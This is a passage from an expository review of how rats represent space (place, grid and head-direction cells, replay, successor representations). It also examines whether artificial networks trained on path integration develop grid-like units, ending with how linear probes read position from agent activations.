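Two later discoveries suggested where a map's distances and directions could come from. The head-direction cells that Muir and Taube recorded in the sunburst maze act as a compass. Jeffery (2024) explains in *The mosaic structure of the mammalian cognitive map* that these cells rely on what the animal sees around it, not on magnetic north. A cell may fire when the rat faces one compass bearing in one room and a quite different bearing in the next. But the cells nearly always shift together, so two cells whose preferred directions are 90 degrees apart in one room usually stay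 90 degrees apart in others.

Hafting, Fyhn and colleagues (2005), in *Microstructure of a spatial map in the entorhinal cortex*, recorded 211 neurons in 14 rats, in a region that supplies much of the hippocampus's input. Earlier experiments had shown that neurons there fire in several places, but the boxes were too small to reveal a pattern. In a circular enclosure two metres wide, each cell fired at points that formed a lattice of equilateral triangles covering the whole floor. Neurons that fire in this pattern are called grid cells. The distance between neighbouring points differed between cells, from 39 to 73 centimetres, but varied by only about three centimetres within a single cell's lattice. Neighbouring grid cells have the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another, so a small group of them covers the whole floor.

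Nothing in the enclosure was arranged in triangles, so the pattern must come from the brain. Landmarks determine how the pattern lines up with the room. When Hafting and colleagues moved a card 90 degrees around the wall, the lattices of all 24 cells they tested rotated with it. When they turned off the lights for half an hour, the spacing stayed the same, though in most cells the firing points shifted a little.

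Grid cells keep their firing pattern in the dark, which suggests that the grid depends on path integration. But rats are poor at path integration without help. Eichenbaum (2017), in *The role of the hippocampus in navigation is memory*, describes an experiment in which rats in the dark could return to the start only after paths of up to two metres with a single turn. People managed eight to ten metres and two or three turns. Touching the walls probably helps, since Jeffery reports that contact with a boundary corrects drift in grid cells.

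### How several grids fix one position

A single grid cell gives little information about position because it fires in the same way at dozens of points. Several grids with different spacings can together identify position much better. Suppose a rat on a straight track has one group of grid cells, called a module, whose pattern repeats every three steps, and another whose pattern repeats every four. The cells active in a module indicate its phase, which is how far the rat has gone since the pattern last repeated.

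| Position on the track | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase, three-step module | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Phase, four-step module | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If the phases are 1 and 3, the three-step module puts the rat at position 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the four-step module puts it at 3, 7 or 11. Only position 7 fits both. No pair of phases recurs until step 12, so two modules that each repeat within four steps can distinguish 12 positions.

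*What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location* (Fiete, Burak and Brookings, 2008) shows how quickly the range of positions that grid cells can identify grows as grid spacings are added. When no two spacings share a common factor, the number of positions is the product of the spacings. Spacings of 13, 15, 16, 17 and 19 steps can identify 1,007,760 positions. With one dedicated place cell per position, the brain would need over a million cells to cover the same range.

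The code also makes it easy to track movement. If the rat walks four steps on from position 7, each module adds four to its phase without using information from the other. The three-step module goes from 1 to 5, which wraps to 2, and the four-step module goes from 3 to 7, which wraps to 3. The phases 2 and 3 together represent position 11.

Real neurons encode phases imprecisely, which can make distant positions hard to tell apart. Fiete and colleagues consider spacings of 6.3, 11.9 and 15.4 centimetres, whose combined phases in principle do not repeat exactly for more than 23 metres. After 108 centimetres, though, all three are within a centimetre of where they started, so a brain that could read phases only to the nearest centimetre would confuse that position with the starting point. The researchers calculated that 12 modules, with phases readable to a fifth of the spacing, could still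 cover two kilometres at a resolution of six centimetres, which is probably more than a rat needs.

No one has found 12 modules in a rat. In *The entorhinal grid map is discretized* (2012), Stensola and colleagues reported on 968 grid cells from 15 rats. They found at most four or perhaps five modules in any one animal, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the one before, and expected the full number to be below ten. One rat had spacings of 38.8, 48.4, 65.0 and 98.4 centimetres. Five repeats of the smallest grid cover 194 centimetres, four of the next 193.6, three of the next 195 and two of the largest 196.8. If the four grids lined up along a track, a rat that ran 194 centimetres would return to within three centimetres of its original phase in every module. At the precision that Fiete and colleagues assume, these four modules alone could not distinguish the two ends of a two-metre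 track. On an open floor the modules also differ in orientation, which removes some of these coincidences, and the recordings may have missed modules because the electrodes reached less than half of the region in any direction. Still, the two-kilometre range is calculated for an idealised code, and nobody has measured it in an animal.

### From positions to relations

A code can identify every place without representing how the places relate to each other. A list of room names, for instance, does not show which rooms adjoin. An experimenter can decode two positions from a rat's brain and measure the distance between them, but this does not show that the rat's brain represents that distance.

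Grid cells come closer to having their own measure of distance, since adding a movement to the phases gives the right new position. The relations among grid cells also seem not to depend on the rat's surroundings. In 2022, researchers recorded many cells of one module together and found that their joint activity had the shape of a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. A pattern that repeats in two directions should produce this shape, much as a video game character who leaves the screen on the right reappears on the left. The cells kept their positions on the torus in different environments and during sleep, when the rat was not moving through any environment. If each cell were only responding to nearby landmarks, the pattern should not have persisted.

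However, it is difficult to work out long distances from this code. With spacings of 17, 18 and 19 steps, position 16 has phases 16, 16 and 16, and position 5,813 has phases 16, 17 and 18. The activity is almost the same at both positions, although they are nearly as far apart as the code allows. Fiete and colleagues conclude that a simple weighted sum of grid-cell activity cannot give distances beyond the width of a firing area in the largest grid. A single module may work well over short distances. In *Hexagons all the way down*, Schøyen, Beshkov and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model of one module until equal steps on the floor caused equal changes in its activity, whatever the direction. The cells' phases then settled into a regular hexagonal arrangement. This may explain why grids look as they do, but it cannot show that rats use them to measure distance.

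When a rat enters a different box, some place cells stop firing, others start, and others fire in a new position, so two cells whose fields were side by side in the old box may fire far apart in the new one. Neuroscientists call this remapping. Jeffery lists small changes that can cause it, such as a different box colour or a different task in the same box. Sometimes the cells fire in the same places and change only how strongly they fire. Because of remapping, a place cell identifies a place only within a particular setting, and a decoder trained on place cells in one room will fail in the next even if the rat has a good map of both. *Self-organization of modular activity of grid cells* points out that grid cells, by contrast, fire in all environments and keep their relations to one another.

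### One map or many pieces

O'Keefe and Nadel imagined a single stable frame, like graph paper laid over the world. Jeffery thinks the recordings fit a mosaic better, made of fragments that differ in scale and accuracy and sometimes overlap. When experimenters stretched a box by moving its walls, place fields and grid patterns stretched too, but only about half as much as the walls moved. Different place cells followed different walls, so the distances between their fields changed. Poulter, Hartley and Lever note in *The Neurobiology of Mammalian Navigation* (2018) that the triangular grid-cell pattern does not appear at all in a maze of parallel corridors joined by hairpin bends. Stensola and colleagues found that different grid-cell modules can respond independently to a change in the shape of a box, which is hard to reconcile with a single rigid frame.

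Some of this is compatible with an inaccurate metric map. But most of the evidence for a metric map comes from small, open boxes, so it is weak evidence of how an animal represents a burrow or a forest. A rat could have an accurate map of each of two rooms and only a remembered route between them. It would then pass a shortcut test within one room and fail one across both, and neither result would describe the animal's knowledge as a whole.

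### Places or predictions

In 2017 Kimberly Stachenfeld, Matthew Botvinick and Samuel Gershman proposed that place cells encode where the animal is about to be. In their account the hippocampus holds a successor representation, a table of expected future visits, and the place cell for a location fires in proportion to how soon and how often the animal is expected to be there. If a rat always runs along a track in the same direction and the discount factor is 0.8 per square, the cell for square 10 would fire at full strength on square 10, at 80 per cent on square 9, 64 per cent on square 8 and 51 per cent on square 7, and not at all from square 11 on. Its firing field would therefore stretch back toward the start of the track.

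Mayank Mehta and colleagues found in 1997 that place fields do behave this way, stretching backward as a rat runs the same track repeatedly. The account also explains why fields should bend around walls, since a place just behind a wall may be many steps away. But the backward stretch has a simpler explanation. If cells that fire in sequence strengthen their connections, each will start to set off the next one early, even if the brain is making no predictions.

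Locked doors provide a sharper test, because they change which places the rat can expect to reach without changing where anything is. In 2021 Éléonore Duvelle and colleagues let rats move among four identical boxes through swing doors that the experimenters could lock in one or both directions. The rats' behaviour showed that they knew which doors worked. Their place cells did not respond to the changes, and fired at doorways much as they did anywhere else. The cells' firing identified the rat's location across all four boxes but did not reflect how the boxes connected. If place cells were a table of expected visits, the cells near a newly locked door should have changed their firing. The table might be elsewhere in the brain, and de Cothi's finding that rats move like successor learners does not depend on where it is. The result is also awkward for the view that place cells are the map,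 because the rats used knowledge of the layout that was not evident in these cells' firing.

### Rats in cloudy water

The water maze, which Richard Morris introduced in the early 1980s, is the standard test of whether a rat needs its hippocampus to find its way. A rat swims in a tank of cloudy water until it bumps into a platform hidden just below the surface. It cannot see, hear or smell the platform from a distance, so over repeated trials it has to learn where the platform is from the objects around the room. Rats with hippocampal damage do badly when they have to start from several points.

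Eichenbaum describes a variation that distinguishes using a map from following a route. Rats with hippocampal damage could learn to reach the platform when they always started from the same place. When the experimenters changed the starting place, undamaged rats swam to the platform by new routes, but the damaged rats could not. This difference resembles Tolman's distinction between strip-maps and comprehensive maps, and it agrees with the lidocaine results from the plus maze.

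A rat can solve the water maze without a map. Poulter and colleagues list several ways, including swimming toward a beacon, keeping a fixed distance and direction from one landmark, and using the shape of the pool. A rat can also circle at the right distance from the wall until it hits the platform. Removing the platform for one trial reveals this strategy, because a circling rat spends no more time in the correct quarter of the pool than in the others. A separate trial with a visible platform shows whether a rat with brain damage can still see and swim, and whether it still wants to get out.

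Damage to the hippocampus removes every kind of cell there, so even a clean result shows only that the hippocampus matters. Eichenbaum suggests that the damaged rats may have been unable to remember an unmarked spot, rather than unable to navigate. Zheng's mice learned quickly without a hippocampus, which makes the evidence from damage even harder to interpret.

### Looking ahead

If animals plan with place cells, the cells should sometimes be active for places where the animal is not. To look for this, researchers record many cells at once and work out which combination is active at each location as the animal runs. They then calculate which location best fits the cells active at a later moment. If a rat is standing at a junction and the cells for the left arm fire one after another, the best fit is a location in the left arm.

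In 2007 Adam Johnson and David Redish used place cell activity to calculate the positions of rats at the choice points of a maze. The calculated position moved ahead of the rat, first down one arm and then down the other, while the rat stayed where it was. These forward sweeps also occurred when rats were recovering from an error. Pezzulo and colleagues connect the sweeps to the hesitation that Tolman studied.

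Kay, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Constant sub-second cycling between representations of possible futures in the hippocampus*, found the same alternation in rats that were moving toward a fork. Activity alternated between the two upcoming paths about eight times a second, in step with a rhythm in the hippocampus. According to Neuroscience News' *Brain's 'GPS system' toggles between present and possible future paths*, the alternation became stronger near the decision point but did not appear to control directly which path the rats took. The alternation could reflect the rat comparing its options, as a planner would need to, but it could also be a by-product of a network in which the cells for each place activate those for neighbouring places.

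Before a journey or during a pause, place cells can also fire in a rapid sequence that follows a path, which neuroscientists call replay. In 2013, two researchers at Johns Hopkins University recorded many place cells in rats that repeatedly had to return to a known "home" well in an open arena. Before a rat set off, the sequences tended to run from its current position to the home well, and they predicted the path it then took. This held even when the combination of start and goal was new to the rat, which is some of the best evidence that place cells take part in choosing new routes.

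*Neuronal signature of spatial decision-making during navigation by freely moving rats* used a dye-like signal to film active cells and reported something similar in a waiting box. On average, 64 per cent of the cells active before the rat left the box corresponded to the path out to the food, and under 4 per cent corresponded only to the path back.

Neural activity that predicts an animal's choice is not always evidence of planning. In *Multiple time-scales of decision-making in the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, researchers could predict from cell activity which way a rat would turn while it was still on the shared central corridor. But a rat about to turn left may already be running closer to the left wall, and the cells could be responding to that. *Place cells on a maze encode routes rather than destinations* tested whether such activity encodes the route or the goal, using four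 routes, the middle two of which ended at the same goal. Cells in the start box and central corridor distinguished between those two routes, so they were encoding the coming path and not the goal. A comprehensive map should stay the same whatever journey the animal is making. Cells whose activity changes with the route look more like a collection of strip-maps, at least on a maze that rats have run many times.

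### Switching the cells on and off

Recording cells cannot show that an animal uses the information they encode, so experimenters have begun to disrupt the cells' activity. In 2012 Shantanu Jadhav and colleagues detected the bursts of activity during which replay occurs and interrupted them while rats learned a W-shaped maze. The rats did worse on the part of the task that required them to remember which arm they had just visited, but performed normally on the part that did not. Interruptions delivered slightly later, outside the bursts, did not have this effect. Place fields were unchanged, so the rats seem to have lost the replay and not the map. However, the experiment showed impaired memory of a recent visit, not impaired planning of a new route.

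Other researchers have stimulated cells instead. In 2015 Karim Benchenane's group in Paris stimulated a part of the brain that produces a feeling of reward each time a chosen place cell fired in sleeping mice. When the mice woke up, they went straight to the place the cell encoded. In 2020 a group in London used light to activate a few place cells in mice running along a virtual corridor, where they had learned to lick for a reward at one spot. When the group activated the cells for that spot while the mice were elsewhere, the mice licked more at their current location. Both results are hard to explain if place cell activity is only a by-product. But each concerns a single place, and a mouse can go to a place that has become attractive without knowing how other places are connected.

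The evidence is weaker for grid cells. Boston University's *Neuroscientists Examine Link Between Theta Rhythm and the Ability of Animals* (2011) presents evidence that grid cells need a particular brain rhythm to keep their pattern, while head-direction cells do not. If so, an experimenter could disrupt the grid pattern without disrupting head-direction cells, but the announcement describes no test of whether the rats got lost. In 2018, a group led by Kevin Allen and Hannah Monyer tested navigation in mice bred without a certain receptor in and around the entorhinal cortex. Removing the receptor disrupted the grid pattern but left other spatial cells largely intact, and the mice were worse at path integration. This supports the idea that grid cells help an animal keep track of where it is, but it does not show that animals use them to work out shortcuts.

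### Map or memory

Eichenbaum argues that the hippocampus is a memory system and that navigation is only its most obvious use. People with hippocampal damage lose the ability to form new memories of all kinds, not only of places. Rats with such damage can alternate between left and right turns in a T-maze as long as they run continuously. They fail when the experimenter adds a delay between runs, which requires more memory but no additional use of a map, because the layout and the turns are the same.

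The cells respond to more than place. *Hierarchical organization of context in the hippocampal episodic code* reports that their activity also depends on the journey and the task. In *Dentate granule cells encode auditory decisions after reinforcement learning in rats*, different groups of cells were active for different sounds and the choices that went with them. In 2017 Dmitriy Aronov and colleagues had rats use a joystick to move a tone through a range of pitches, and found hippocampal and entorhinal cells that fired at particular pitches, much as place cells fire at particular locations. The theoretical paper *Efficient and flexible representation of higher-dimensional cognitive variables with grid cells* extends the arithmetic of several modules to nonspatial quantities.

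Eichenbaum regards this as a return to Tolman's broad use of the word "map". O'Keefe and Nadel had also allowed for this use, suggesting that in people one half of the brain holds spatial maps and the other holds maps of meaning. But a "map" of pitches or social groups is a weaker notion than a map of a maze, because it need not support shortcuts or detours, and few of these experiments tested for anything like them.

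Researchers can ask whether a rat has a map without settling the dispute about what the hippocampus is for. But the dispute does weaken a common inference from the recordings, because finding cells that fire in one place does not show that their function is to represent the layout.

### The standard for artificial agents

*A map of spatial navigation for neuroscience* (2023) argues that it is often unclear which computations the spatial representations seen in experiments contribute to, let alone how. The same problem arises with a neural network trained to navigate. Suppose a program runs the same 20-step route on every trial and has a separate unit that fires at each step. The unit for step 12 will always fire at the same spot, so a plot of its activity will look like a perfect place field, although the program has no map. If the program starts somewhere else, the field will move with the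 starting point, which shows that the unit tracks steps rather than location.

A researcher who finds such units should therefore try new starting points, altered landmarks and a second environment before calling them place cells. To show that the network encodes relations, the researcher also needs to change the layout without moving the agent, as Duvelle's group did with the doors, and check whether the activity changes to match. Neither check shows that the network uses the units to choose a route. For that, the researcher has to alter the encoded position and see whether the agent turns correctly for the new position, as Beckmann and colleagues did with their taxi network. This is far easier in a program than in a rat, so studies of artificial agents have less reason to omit it.

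## Whether trained networks develop place and grid units

Neuroscientists discovered grid cells before they knew what the cells were for. Researchers can study that question by training an artificial network on a task that an animal faces and checking whether its units come to fire like the animal's neurons. If the units develop a lattice firing pattern that they weren't explicitly trained to produce, that task may be what grid cells are for, and the network may have found the same spatial code as the rat. Several prominent papers reported such lattices from 2018 on. Later work showed that the lattices depended heavily on the training setup and much less on the task itself.

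### Tracking position from speed and heading

A simulated rat wanders around an empty box, typically a square 2.2 metres wide. At every step the network receives the rat's speed and heading but not its position. The network is recurrent, so each unit's activity depends partly on the other units' activity a moment earlier, and information can persist. Training adjusts the connections until the network reports the rat's position accurately, which requires path integration. The researchers then let the rat cover the whole floor and average each hidden unit's activity (a hidden unit lies between the input and the output) over each small square of the floor. This gives the same kind of firing map that neuroscientists draw for a place cell.

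The experimenter also has to choose the target encoding, the form in which the network outputs the position. The simplest is a pair of coordinates. Many experimenters instead use a few hundred output units as artificial place cells, and train the network to make each one more active the closer the rat is to that unit's preferred spot. These output units are place units only because the experimenters specified them, so the interesting question is what the hidden units do.

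Researchers usually decide whether a unit is a grid unit by its grid score, which measures how hexagonal its firing map is. They slide a copy of the map over the original and record how well the two match at each offset, which produces a second map. They then rotate the second map about its centre and correlate it with the unrotated version. A hexagonal lattice matches itself after a turn of 60 or 120 degrees and matches badly after 30, 90 or 150. The usual score is the lower of the correlations at 60 and 120 degrees minus the highest of the correlations at 30, 90 and 150. If the first two are 0.8 and 0.7 and the other three are −0.2, −0.1 and −0.3, the score is 0.7 − (−0.1) = 0.8. A square lattice scores below zero because it matches itself at 90 degrees.

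A high grid score doesn't guarantee a lattice. A single triangular blob can score well, and so can some maps of blurred random noise. Blurred noise is therefore a sensible baseline, and the units reported in early papers did not always score above it.

### The first reports

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained networks of 100 units to report the rat's coordinates. Some hidden units fired at several spots in a regular lattice, while others fired along a wall or in stripes. The lattice was rectangular in a square box and closer to triangular in a triangular or hexagonal one, whereas a rat's grid cells fire in a triangular lattice even in a square box. The networks' lattices also had few repeats, and all had about the same spacing.

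Two additions to the training were essential. Cueva and Wei penalised high activity, as a stand-in for the energy that neurons use, and added noise while often setting the rat's speed to zero, so that the network had to hold its position in memory. They reported that no lattices appeared without the penalty, an early sign that learning to path-integrate isn't enough to produce them.

In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues at DeepMind trained a larger network to reproduce the activity of artificial place cells and head-direction cells. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer passed their threshold for grid cells. They wrote that grid patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate".

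They then built this network into an agent trained by reinforcement learning to find a goal in simulated mazes. When the agent reached the goal, it stored the activity of the grid-like layer there, and on later attempts it could compare this with the layer's current activity. It found its way back better than agents without the layer. In a straightened version of the sunburst maze, it went through newly opened doorways that shortened the route. Silencing the most grid-like units hurt its performance more than silencing as many other units in the layer.

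This goes further than most work on grid units, because it connects the units to behaviour. But comparing two stored positions gives a direction and a distance, and path integration alone can produce that kind of shortcut, as Bennett pointed out for animals. It is also unclear how grid-like the units were. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that they scored no higher than blurred noise. When the simulated rat walked through a gap where a wall had been during training, the units' activity usually froze, whereas real grid cells keep their firing pattern. Silencing the units may have hurt the agent because they carried a lot of information about position, whatever the shape of their firing maps.

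### Why a lattice appears

Sorscher and colleagues found clear hexagonal patterns in their networks' hidden units and proposed an explanation, first published in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019). Their networks must produce the activity of each artificial place cell as a weighted sum of the hidden units' activity, so the most useful hidden patterns are those that contribute to many place cells at once.

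Any firing map is a sum of striped waves of various widths and directions. If each target place cell is a bump of activity surrounded by a ring of inhibition, waves of one particular width are the most useful. Their direction hardly matters because the bumps are round, so the network can mix waves of that width in any directions, and by default it produces irregular blotches.

The choice of mixture narrows if the units, like real neurons, cannot have negative activity. The best mixture is then the one with the shallowest troughs. The sum of two waves crossing at right angles, cos a + cos b, ranges from 2 to −2. Three waves whose stripes are 60 degrees apart add up to a hexagonal lattice, which can reach 3 but never falls below −1.5.

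Sorscher's group tried this on three quite different networks and got the same results in each:

| Target place cells | Negative activity allowed | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| Wide bumps | Yes | Square lattices |
| Bumps with an inhibitory ring | Yes | Irregular patterns |
| Bumps with an inhibitory ring | No | Hexagonal lattices |

Wide bumps favour waves so long that only a few fit into the box. Most of these run parallel to the walls, and together they make a square pattern. The theory explains a good deal, but one of the three networks developed the same lattices without path-integrating. It received the place-cell activity directly and had no movements to add up. The first highlight of the 2023 paper nevertheless attributes the lattices to path integration combined with nonnegative firing, and doesn't mention the inhibitory ring.

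### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, asked how often networks that learn to path-integrate also develop grid units. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the type of network, the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its activity), the training algorithm, the target encoding and the random starting connections. They counted a network as a path integrator if its position error was under 10 centimetres. Their standard for grid units was generous, requiring only one hidden unit with a grid score above 0.8.

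Most of the networks learned to path-integrate, but fewer than 10 per cent of these had even one possible grid unit. That percentage depends on which settings the researchers included, and they deliberately concentrated on settings that had produced grids before, so it doesn't describe path integration in general. The results for each target encoding are more informative. Networks trained to output coordinates, an angle and distance, or plain bump-shaped place cells never developed lattices. Lattices appeared only when the target was a difference of softmaxes. This is a bump minus a wider bump, each first scaled so that its values add up to one, which makes the excitation and inhibition balance.

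Schaeffer and colleagues found that the earlier papers described a plain difference of two bumps of equal height, while the code used the softmax version. The plain version with equal heights gave no lattices. When the researchers searched the range of heights that the theory allows, one run did as well as the softmax target, but two more runs with the same settings and different random starting connections did not.

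Other results suggested that the lattices depended on the programmer's choice of training targets. The width of the target place cells' firing fields set the lattice spacing, so the spacing was not a prediction about the brain. Each network developed only one spacing, while a rat has several. Unlike the targets, real place cells have no inhibitory ring, often fire in more than one place, and have fields of different sizes. When the targets had several fields of various sizes, the networks tracked position just as accurately but developed no grid units.

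### The reply and the answer to it

In November 2022, Sorscher's group replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2022) that none of this contradicted their theory, because hexagonal grids "robustly emerge precisely when prior theory predicts they should". This is a fair defence of the theory, in which the targets had always mattered. It is a weaker defence of the claim that path integration produces grids, since the theory concerns the shape of the targets and would apply even without movement.

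Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, made that objection and reran the disputed experiments. One dispute was about how sensitive the lattices are to the width of the target place cells. Schaeffer had reported that lattices formed well at 12 centimetres but not at 11 or 13. The reply showed lattices at all three widths, using networks of 4,096 units instead of 1,024. Schaeffer's group then trained networks of 4,096 units on widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and again found lattices at some widths and not others. The two sides still disagree about the results between 11 and 13 centimetres, but nobody has shown that lattices are robust outside that range.

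The other dispute was about plain bump targets, which would be easier to defend biologically. Sorscher's group released code in which these targets produced square lattices. The code used a more elaborate network, similar to Banino's, with a high rate of dropout, which switches off a random share of the units at each training step. When Schaeffer's group lowered the dropout rate or the learning rate, or changed the training algorithm, the lattices vanished but path integration was as good as before.

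Both groups could be mostly right. Sorscher's theory identifies which training targets favour a lattice, and Schaeffer's experiments show that networks trained on path integration have no general tendency to form one. Schaeffer's result matters more for the question of internal maps. Thousands of networks tracked their position to within 10 centimetres without a single grid unit, so the absence of grid units is no evidence that an agent can't track its position.

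Li, Deng and Wang (2020), in *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks*, found grid-like units in networks trained on non-spatial tasks, given suitable training settings. They took this as support for the idea that grids are a generally useful code, but it also means that a grid-like unit is weak evidence that the network represents space.

In *Neural Network based Successor Representations of Space and Language* (Stoewer, Schlieker and colleagues, 2022), a network learned which squares of a ten-by-ten room lead to which. The researchers computed a successor table from its predictions and extracted the table's eigenvectors, the basic patterns from which it can be rebuilt. These resembled the firing patterns of grid cells, but no unit in the network fired that way. The patterns are a mathematical property of random steps in a square room, so they could have been computed from the room's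 layout without training a network.

### What path integration does explain

Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, review the competing models of grid cells, including their own, and conclude that path integration is necessary but not sufficient to explain these cells.

Within one module of a rat's grid cells, the lattices are aligned, shifted copies of one another. Networks trained only to encode position, without path integration, can produce hexagonal lattices, but their axes are rotated relative to one another, often by about 30 degrees. Adding path integration aligns the axes.

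Shifted copies make it easy to update a position. If one cell in a module is active and the rat steps north, the next active cell is always the one whose lattice lies one step further north, whichever of its many firing spots the rat is in. Cells with unrelated patterns would need a separate rule for every place. As an equation, the requirement is

g(x + Δx) = W(Δx) g(x)

where g(x) is the activity of all the cells when the rat is at x, and W(Δx) is a table of connection strengths for the movement Δx. The same table has to work from every starting point.

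Shifted copies are a poor choice if the only aim is to tell places apart, because two places that look identical to one cell look identical to its whole module. A set of modules with different spacings solves this, but models develop several modules only if the training objective has a particular form. Many objectives keep rewarding the network for pushing apart the codes of places that are already easy to distinguish. Dorrell and colleagues proposed a penalty for each pair of places,

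exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance between the two codes and σ sets how much distance is enough. With σ = 1, moving two identical codes to a distance of 1 cuts the penalty from 1 to 0.61. Moving them from 3 to 4 cuts it only from 0.011 to 0.0003. The network therefore spends its effort on places it still confuses. With few units, nonnegative activity and path integration, this gives several aligned modules. With plenty of units, place cells are the best code whatever else the experimenter requires.

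Banino and Sorscher were partly right to connect grid cells with path integration, but the connection needs conditions that their main claims left out. *Emergence of Grid-like Representations by Training Recurrent Networks with Conformal Normalization* (2023) also describes an extra condition that was crucial for hexagonal firing patterns, which is that equal steps in any direction change the network's internal activity by equal amounts. No trained network yet reproduces everything found in rats, which also have cells that fire on a lattice only when the animal is heading in a particular direction. These cells have not appeared in trained networks with the role they seem to have in the brain.

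### Whether the networks use their grid units

Schøyen, Pettersen and their colleagues found that ordinary recurrent networks can contain grid units they don't use. According to Dorrell and Whittington, the networks could path-integrate without their grid cells and seemed to rely on other units, which fired in parallel bands across the floor. Chu and colleagues explained in 2025 that the network splits movement across the floor into movement along two separate lines and tracks each with its own group of band-like units. It then combines the bands into a lattice because the training objective rewards lattices.

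In mice, by contrast, Allen and Monyer's group showed that disrupting the grid pattern impaired path integration. Similar-looking cells in a network and a mouse can thus play different roles, and researchers can detect the difference only by removing the cells.

Even a network that depends on its grid units would pass only part of a test for a cognitive map. These boxes have no corridors, doors or blocked paths, so the network learns where it is but not how places connect, except that each one leads to its neighbours. Banino's agent did face mazes with walls and doorways, but its grid-like layer was trained to predict position and heading, not which places connect.

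### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

James Whittington and colleagues published a model in 2020 that learns which place leads to which. They named it the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, after Edward Tolman and Howard Eichenbaum, because it treats spatial maps and memory as one problem. Its central idea is to store the structure of an environment separately from its contents.

The model keeps a code g for where it is in the structure and a code x for what it sees there, and it stores the pair as a memory at each place. When it moves, it updates g from the movement alone, then predicts what it will see by looking up the x it last stored with that value of g. It is trained only to predict the next object, in many environments that share the same structure but contain different objects.

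Suppose the model starts at a cup, steps north to a shoe, east to a lamp and south to a book, then steps west for the first time. A learner that stored only which object follows which could not predict what comes next. But the model has learned from other environments that stepping north, east, south and west leads back to the start, so its g returns to the starting value and it predicts the cup. This is a simple case of inferring a route from a map. The same method works for other structures, such as a family tree in which a parent's sister is an aunt.

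In the model, the units for g resemble grid cells and other cells of the entorhinal cortex, and the units that store pairs resemble place cells. The model also predicts how place cells remap. A place unit fires for a combination of position and content, so when the contents change, it should fire at a different spot where the same grid cells are active, rather than at a random one. Whittington's group checked this in existing recordings from rats and mice and found that place cells tended to keep their relation to grid cells. This is better evidence than a resemblance, since nobody had designed the model to fit those recordings.

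The grid patterns in this model are weaker evidence because, as Dorrell and Whittington acknowledge, its designers built the separate modules into the network. Training produced the hexagons within the modules, but the model can't explain why there are modules.

In 2022 Whittington, Joseph Warren and Timothy Behrens showed that the model's memory is closely related to a transformer. A transformer's central operation, called attention, compares a query with a set of keys and returns a weighted average of the values attached to them. In the transformer version of the model, the current position code is the query, the stored position codes are the keys, and the stored observations are the values. The prediction is

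x̂ = Σ wᵢ xᵢ, with wᵢ = exp(g · gᵢ) / Σ exp(g · gⱼ)

The product g · gᵢ is large when the current position code matches the one in memory i, so the best-matching memory contributes most. The original model also weights memories by how well they match, but without the exponential, so similar memories interfere more.

The equivalence holds only under conditions that an ordinary language model does not meet. Queries and keys must come from the position code alone and values from the observations alone, and the position code must change with the agent's movements. In a standard transformer, the position code depends on word order. The result shows that a transformer could hold a cognitive map in this form, but separate tests are needed to show whether a particular one does.

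### What to ask for when someone reports grid units

It helps first to check what the experimenters varied, above all whether they tried other target encodings. If the lattice disappears when the targets change while position tracking stays accurate, the lattice came from the targets. It also helps to read the code, because it contains the softmax targets that mattered most, which the papers didn't describe.

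The number of networks and units matters because some lattices appear by chance. If 1 per cent of blurred noise maps pass the threshold, a network of 4,096 units will have about 41 "grid units" by chance. If 5 per cent of networks pass some test by chance, a researcher who trains 50 has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes. Researchers should therefore report how many networks they trained, how many showed the pattern and how noise scored on the same measure.

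A close statistical match to brain recordings does not show that a network has developed grid units. An earlier study had found that networks of Sorscher's type predicted the activity of mouse entorhinal neurons nearly as well as other mice did, but Schaeffer and colleagues found few grid units in such networks. They suspected that networks with more varied internal patterns predict better because they give the statistical fit more patterns to combine. In the earlier study, networks with more varied patterns did tend to predict better. Schaeffer and colleagues cautioned that this evidence was preliminary, but two other groups then found the same relationship for vision and hearing.

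Researchers should silence the grid units and test which abilities the network loses. They should compare the effect with that of silencing an equal number of other units that are about as active and carry about as much information about position. Otherwise, the impairment may have nothing to do with the grid units' lattice firing pattern. Measuring position tracking and route choice separately is also useful, because an agent can get lost either when it can no longer track its position or when it no longer represents how places connect.

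## Reading a map out of an agent's memory

Thousands of the networks that Schaeffer's group trained could track their position without any grid units. Trying to read a position or floor plan directly from a network's activations is therefore a better test of whether they contain one than looking for grid patterns. The usual tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict some quantity from the activations. The simplest kind is a linear probe.

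### The procedure

After training the agent, the researcher freezes its connections so that they can't adapt to the probe, then runs it through many environments. At every step, the researcher records the agent's activations and the right answer, such as its true position or which squares around it are open floor. The researcher trains the probe on the records from some environments and tests it on environments new to both the probe and the agent. The researcher then repeats the procedure with an untrained copy of the network, whose connections are still random, moving it along the same paths.

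To predict position, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations for each coordinate. Let A be a table with a row for every recorded moment and a column for every unit, and let Y hold the true coordinates. The researcher picks the weights W that minimise

‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The first term is the squared error. The second penalises large weights, to keep a probe with thousands of weights from fitting chance patterns in the records, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The usual score is R², one minus the ratio of the probe's squared error to the squared error from always guessing the average position. A perfect probe scores 1, one that does no better than that guess scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0.

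The untrained copy's score is the baseline. Training explains only what the trained network adds to it.

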